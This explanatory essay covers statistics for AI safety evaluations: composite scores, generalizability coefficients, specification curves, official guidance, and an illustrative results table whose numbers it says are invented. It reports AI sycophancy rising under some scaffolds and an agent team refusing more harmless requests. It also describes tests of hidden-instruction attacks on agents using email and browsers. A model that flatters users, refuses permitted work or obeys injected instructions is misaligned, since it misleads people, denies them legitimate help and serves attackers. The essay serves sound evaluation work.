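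Selecting the largest gap to report can also exaggerate harm. Gringras's most striking contrast is on sycophancy, where the changes in Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 differ by 35.6 points, the widest gap among five models. If the true change were the same for all five, and each estimate had a standard error of about 3 points, the widest measured gap would still average about 7 points. A gap of 35.6 points is far too large for selection to explain, but a gap of 8 or 10 points would have been little evidence of a real difference.

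### What one safety number can measure

A composite score combines several benchmarks into one number. Its value depends on the weights, which are often unrelated to the harms involved. Gringras's combined rate weights each benchmark by its number of answers, so TruthfulQA counts for more than sycophancy. With these weights, map-reduce lowers safety by 7.3 points. Weighting the four benchmarks equally would reduce the fall to 5.2 points, and giving enough weight to XSTest and OR-Bench would produce a gain.

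An average can also hide the harm that matters most to a particular user. Under map-reduce, DeepSeek's rate of stereotyped answers on BBQ rose from 2.7% to 28.9%. A bank that screens loan applications would need to know about that increase, and better calibrated refusals on other benchmarks would not make up for it.

Gringras found that the choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of the variation in outcomes, and the choice of scaffold 0.5%. Much of the benchmarks' share comes from the sycophancy benchmark, where the safe rate over all designs is about 34%, compared with roughly 75% to 87% on the others. An average over a different set of benchmarks could therefore be much higher or lower without any change in the models.

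The choice of scaffold can matter even though it explains only 0.5% of the variation in answers. Each answer is either safe or unsafe, so single answers vary widely, and even a large change in the average explains little of that variation. The four designs had combined safe rates of 75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6%. The variance of these four rates is 8.6 squared percentage points, while the variance of single answers is about 1,940, which gives a share of 0.4%, close to the reported figure. Even with a share this small, the design with the lowest safe rate produces about one more unsafe answer in every 14 questions than the design with the highest.

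#### How reliable the composite is

The reliability of a composite is the extent to which it would rank models in the same way if the evaluator had chosen other benchmarks of the same general kind. Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, measures this with a coefficient called G. In its simplest form, for models scored on k benchmarks,

G = V₁ / (V₁ + V₂/k)

where V₁ is the variance between the models' general levels of safety. V₂ is the variance of their departures from those levels on particular benchmarks, including chance error. G runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly the correlation to expect between composites from two different sets of k benchmarks.

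Suppose the models' general levels have a standard deviation of 5 points, and a model's score on any one benchmark typically differs from its general level by 17.3 points. Then V₁ is 25 and V₂ is 300, so with four benchmarks G is 25/(25 + 75), or 0.25. Most of the variation between the composites would reflect which benchmarks the evaluator happened to choose. Raising G to 0.8 would take 48 benchmarks.

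Gringras obtained almost the same value, 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. At 0, the composite would be no guide to how the models would rank on other benchmarks, while at 0.879 the ranking would stay almost the same. The interval is wide partly because the study has only six models and four benchmarks, one of which has no data for Gemini. Gringras concludes only that a composite this uncertain should not decide whether a model is released, which is a fair reading because the interval does not prove that composites are useless.

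#### When a composite is useful

There are good reasons to calculate a composite anyway. Anyone who decides whether to release a system has to weigh its strengths against its weaknesses, and publishing the weights at least lets others criticise that judgement. A composite fixed in advance also replaces several tests with one, so it needs no correction for multiple comparisons and stops the developer choosing a favourable benchmark afterwards.

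Pooling all 2,617 of Gringras's items would also let the study detect smaller changes. The smallest fall it could reliably detect would be about 2.5 points, compared with 5.8 points on a benchmark of 500 items. Pooling helps most when a change affects every benchmark in the same direction, and least when gains on some benchmarks cancel losses on others.

Composite scores work well for following trends. The researchers at Princeton University want evaluation reports to score each dimension of reliability separately, but they also average consistency, robustness and predictability to follow reliability over time. They leave safety out of this average. In their comment to NIST, they argue that averages hide the severity of failures, and that a system with rare catastrophic failures may be less acceptable than one that fails more often but harmlessly.

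Reporting the worst benchmark score instead of the average keeps a good score from cancelling a bad one, and the International Network recommends worst-case statistics for assessing risk. But the lowest of several noisy scores tends to fall below the true score. If a system has a true safe rate of 90% on five benchmarks, each with 100 items, its lowest score will average between 86% and 87%. Setting a minimum score for each benchmark in advance avoids selecting a benchmark by its result. A composite score can then be used to follow the trend over time, and the separate scores to decide on release.

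### Rerunning the analysis under other choices

Evaluators make many choices that others could reasonably make differently, such as which models to include and how to count unreadable answers. In Gringras's results for Gemini on the multiple-choice benchmarks, the ReAct loop lowered the safe rate by 1.6 points when unreadable answers counted as unsafe, but raised it by 0.6 points when they were left out. An evaluator who reported only one of these figures could make the loop look either harmful or helpful, depending on which one they chose.

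A specification curve shows how much such choices affect the estimate. The evaluator lists the defensible options for each choice, runs the analysis with every combination (each one a "specification"), and plots the estimates from lowest to highest. Gringras listed 29 choices before collecting data. The main curve varies three of them (benchmarks, models and the treatment of unreadable answers) in 18 specifications. A broader exploratory curve varies nine choices, for five models, in 384 specifications. The original plan was for between 1,000 and 2,000.

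The effect of map-reduce was significant in all 18 specifications of the main curve. The critic's effect was much less stable. The main analysis showed a small but significant 0.8-point drop in safety, while 74.2% of the specifications in the exploratory curve showed a significant improvement. The direction of the critic's average effect therefore depends on the analysis, so neither result supports a general claim that critics make systems safer or less safe.

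The 74.2% is a share of the 384 specifications, not the probability that a critic helps. All the specifications reuse the same answers, and the share would have been different if Gringras had varied other choices. A specification curve also can't reveal an error that affects every specification. For example, only a new experiment could show how much of the map-reduce loss came from the missing answer options.

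Publishing a list of departures from the plan is an easier safeguard, and every evaluator can adopt it. Gringras's list has nine entries, four of them since resolved. Gringras discloses that the items first registered as a sycophancy test turned out to test facts about AI. Gringras kept them as a control and added real sycophancy items through an addendum. Without that disclosure, a reader could not tell whether Gringras had replaced the benchmark because of its results.

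### What official guidance asks for

The main US guidance is NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. NIST announced the initial public draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on January 30, 2026, with comments open until March 31. NIST does not appear to have published a final version by early December. The voluntary practices cover choosing and running benchmarks, and analysing and reporting the results. A companion report, NIST AI 800-3, covers NIST's mixed models.

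According to the Princeton comment, NIST's draft asks evaluators to qualify their claims and to quantify uncertainty from both the choice of items and the randomness of the answers. NIST also suggests reporting results for individual items as well as totals, and treats the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers want NIST to also ask for the worst outcomes and the distribution of failure severity. They argue that nobody can properly assess an agent's safety without transcripts.

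In July 2026 the International Network finished its guide for outside evaluators, which the Singapore AI Safety Institute hosts. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as the Network's first best-practice document. It asks evaluators to:

- report standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals (the Bayesian equivalent);
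- use a power analysis to choose the number of items, where possible;
- keep full logs, including those of the judge model;
- preregister, which here includes approving the experiments and draft reports before setting up the model for testing.

The guide is a good minimum standard for a single score, but it excludes much of what a multi-agent safety evaluation needs, including tests of agents, propensities and safeguards, and the interpretation of results. Its advice on reporting uncertainty is one sentence in a list of common problems, and it gives no rule for multiple comparisons or composite scores.

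The American and international documents are not independent, because the Network built its guide on the NIST draft. NIST also says that an earlier consensus among the Network's members reflected NIST's own work, so the agreement between the documents adds little evidence that the practices are right. The European Union goes further than voluntary advice. The Network notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

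NIST has since moved on to evaluating uplift, the improvement in what people can do with AI's help. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), it opened a new draft, SP 2400-801, for comment from November 24, 2026 to February 22, 2027. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.)

### What developers report

Published results are often less complete than recommended here. Chandrahas describes the dominant practice as reporting one accuracy figure per model and calling the model with the higher figure better, without testing the difference. Gringras notes that most published safety scores are for models without a scaffold, and Anderson found almost no tests of groups of agents in system cards. None of the three counted how many recent system cards report confidence intervals, so it is unclear from their work how often cards omit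 them.

Some developers publish enough for a reader to judge the uncertainty. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 gave margins of error, and the card for Claude Opus 5 gives the number of browser scenarios, from which a reader can calculate an upper limit. To also allow paired comparisons, developers would have to release each item's result, or at least the number of items on which only one system was safe.

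### A model table

The table below gives the full results for the comparisons above and adds a test that applies only to groups. Team 1.4 has a planner, two workers and a critic, all running the same version of one model. The single-model results use that version with the same tools. All the numbers are invented.

| | Bias questions | Harmless requests | Hidden instructions | Leaks between agents | Office tasks |
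|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | Correct answer | Request answered | No attack succeeds in 10 attempts | No private record reaches the wrong agent | Task completed |
| Configuration | Team 1.4, no tools | Team 1.4, no tools | Team 1.4, email and browser | Team 1.4, shared memory | Team 1.4, office software |
| Items | 500 | 300 | 200 | 40 | 100 |
| Runs per item | 1 | 1 | 10, scored together | 1 | 4 |
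| Clusters | 500 questions | 60 templates | 200 scenarios | 40 episodes | 100 tasks |
| Target | New questions of this kind | New templates | New scenarios, same attack method | New episodes | New tasks |
| Scorer | Answer key | People, blind to the system | Code that checks emails and web actions | Code that searches the logs | Code that checks the files |
| Team's success rate | 86.8% | 88.0% | 90.5% | 100% | 61.0% |
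| 95% interval | 83.6% to 89.5% | 82.4% to 93.6% | 85.6% to 93.8% | At least 92.8% | 53.5% to 68.5% |
| Interval method | Wilson | t, on template averages | Wilson | Exact one-sided limit | t, on task averages |
| Single model's success rate | 90.0% | 92.0% | 95.0% | No counterpart | 55.0% |
| Paired difference (pp) | −3.2 (−6.3 to −0.1) | −4.0 (−7.2 to −0.8) | −4.5 (−8.7 to −0.3) | No counterpart | +6.0 (+2.1 to +9.9) |
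| p-value, then Holm-adjusted | 0.046, 0.082 | 0.015, 0.045 | 0.041, 0.082 | None | 0.003, 0.012 |

Notes under such a table should state how many configurations the evaluator tried, which comparisons they planned in advance, and how many episodes did not finish. If a judge model had scored the harmless requests, the notes would also need its sensitivity and specificity for each system.

The team completes more office tasks than the single model but also refuses more harmless requests, and both differences remain significant after Holm's correction. Its lower scores on bias questions and hidden instructions are not significant after the correction, but this does not show that the team is as safe as the single model. The possible drop on hidden instructions deserves another test before anyone gives the team access to a real mailbox. With 360 new scenarios, that test would have about an 80%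 chance of detecting a drop of 4.5 points.
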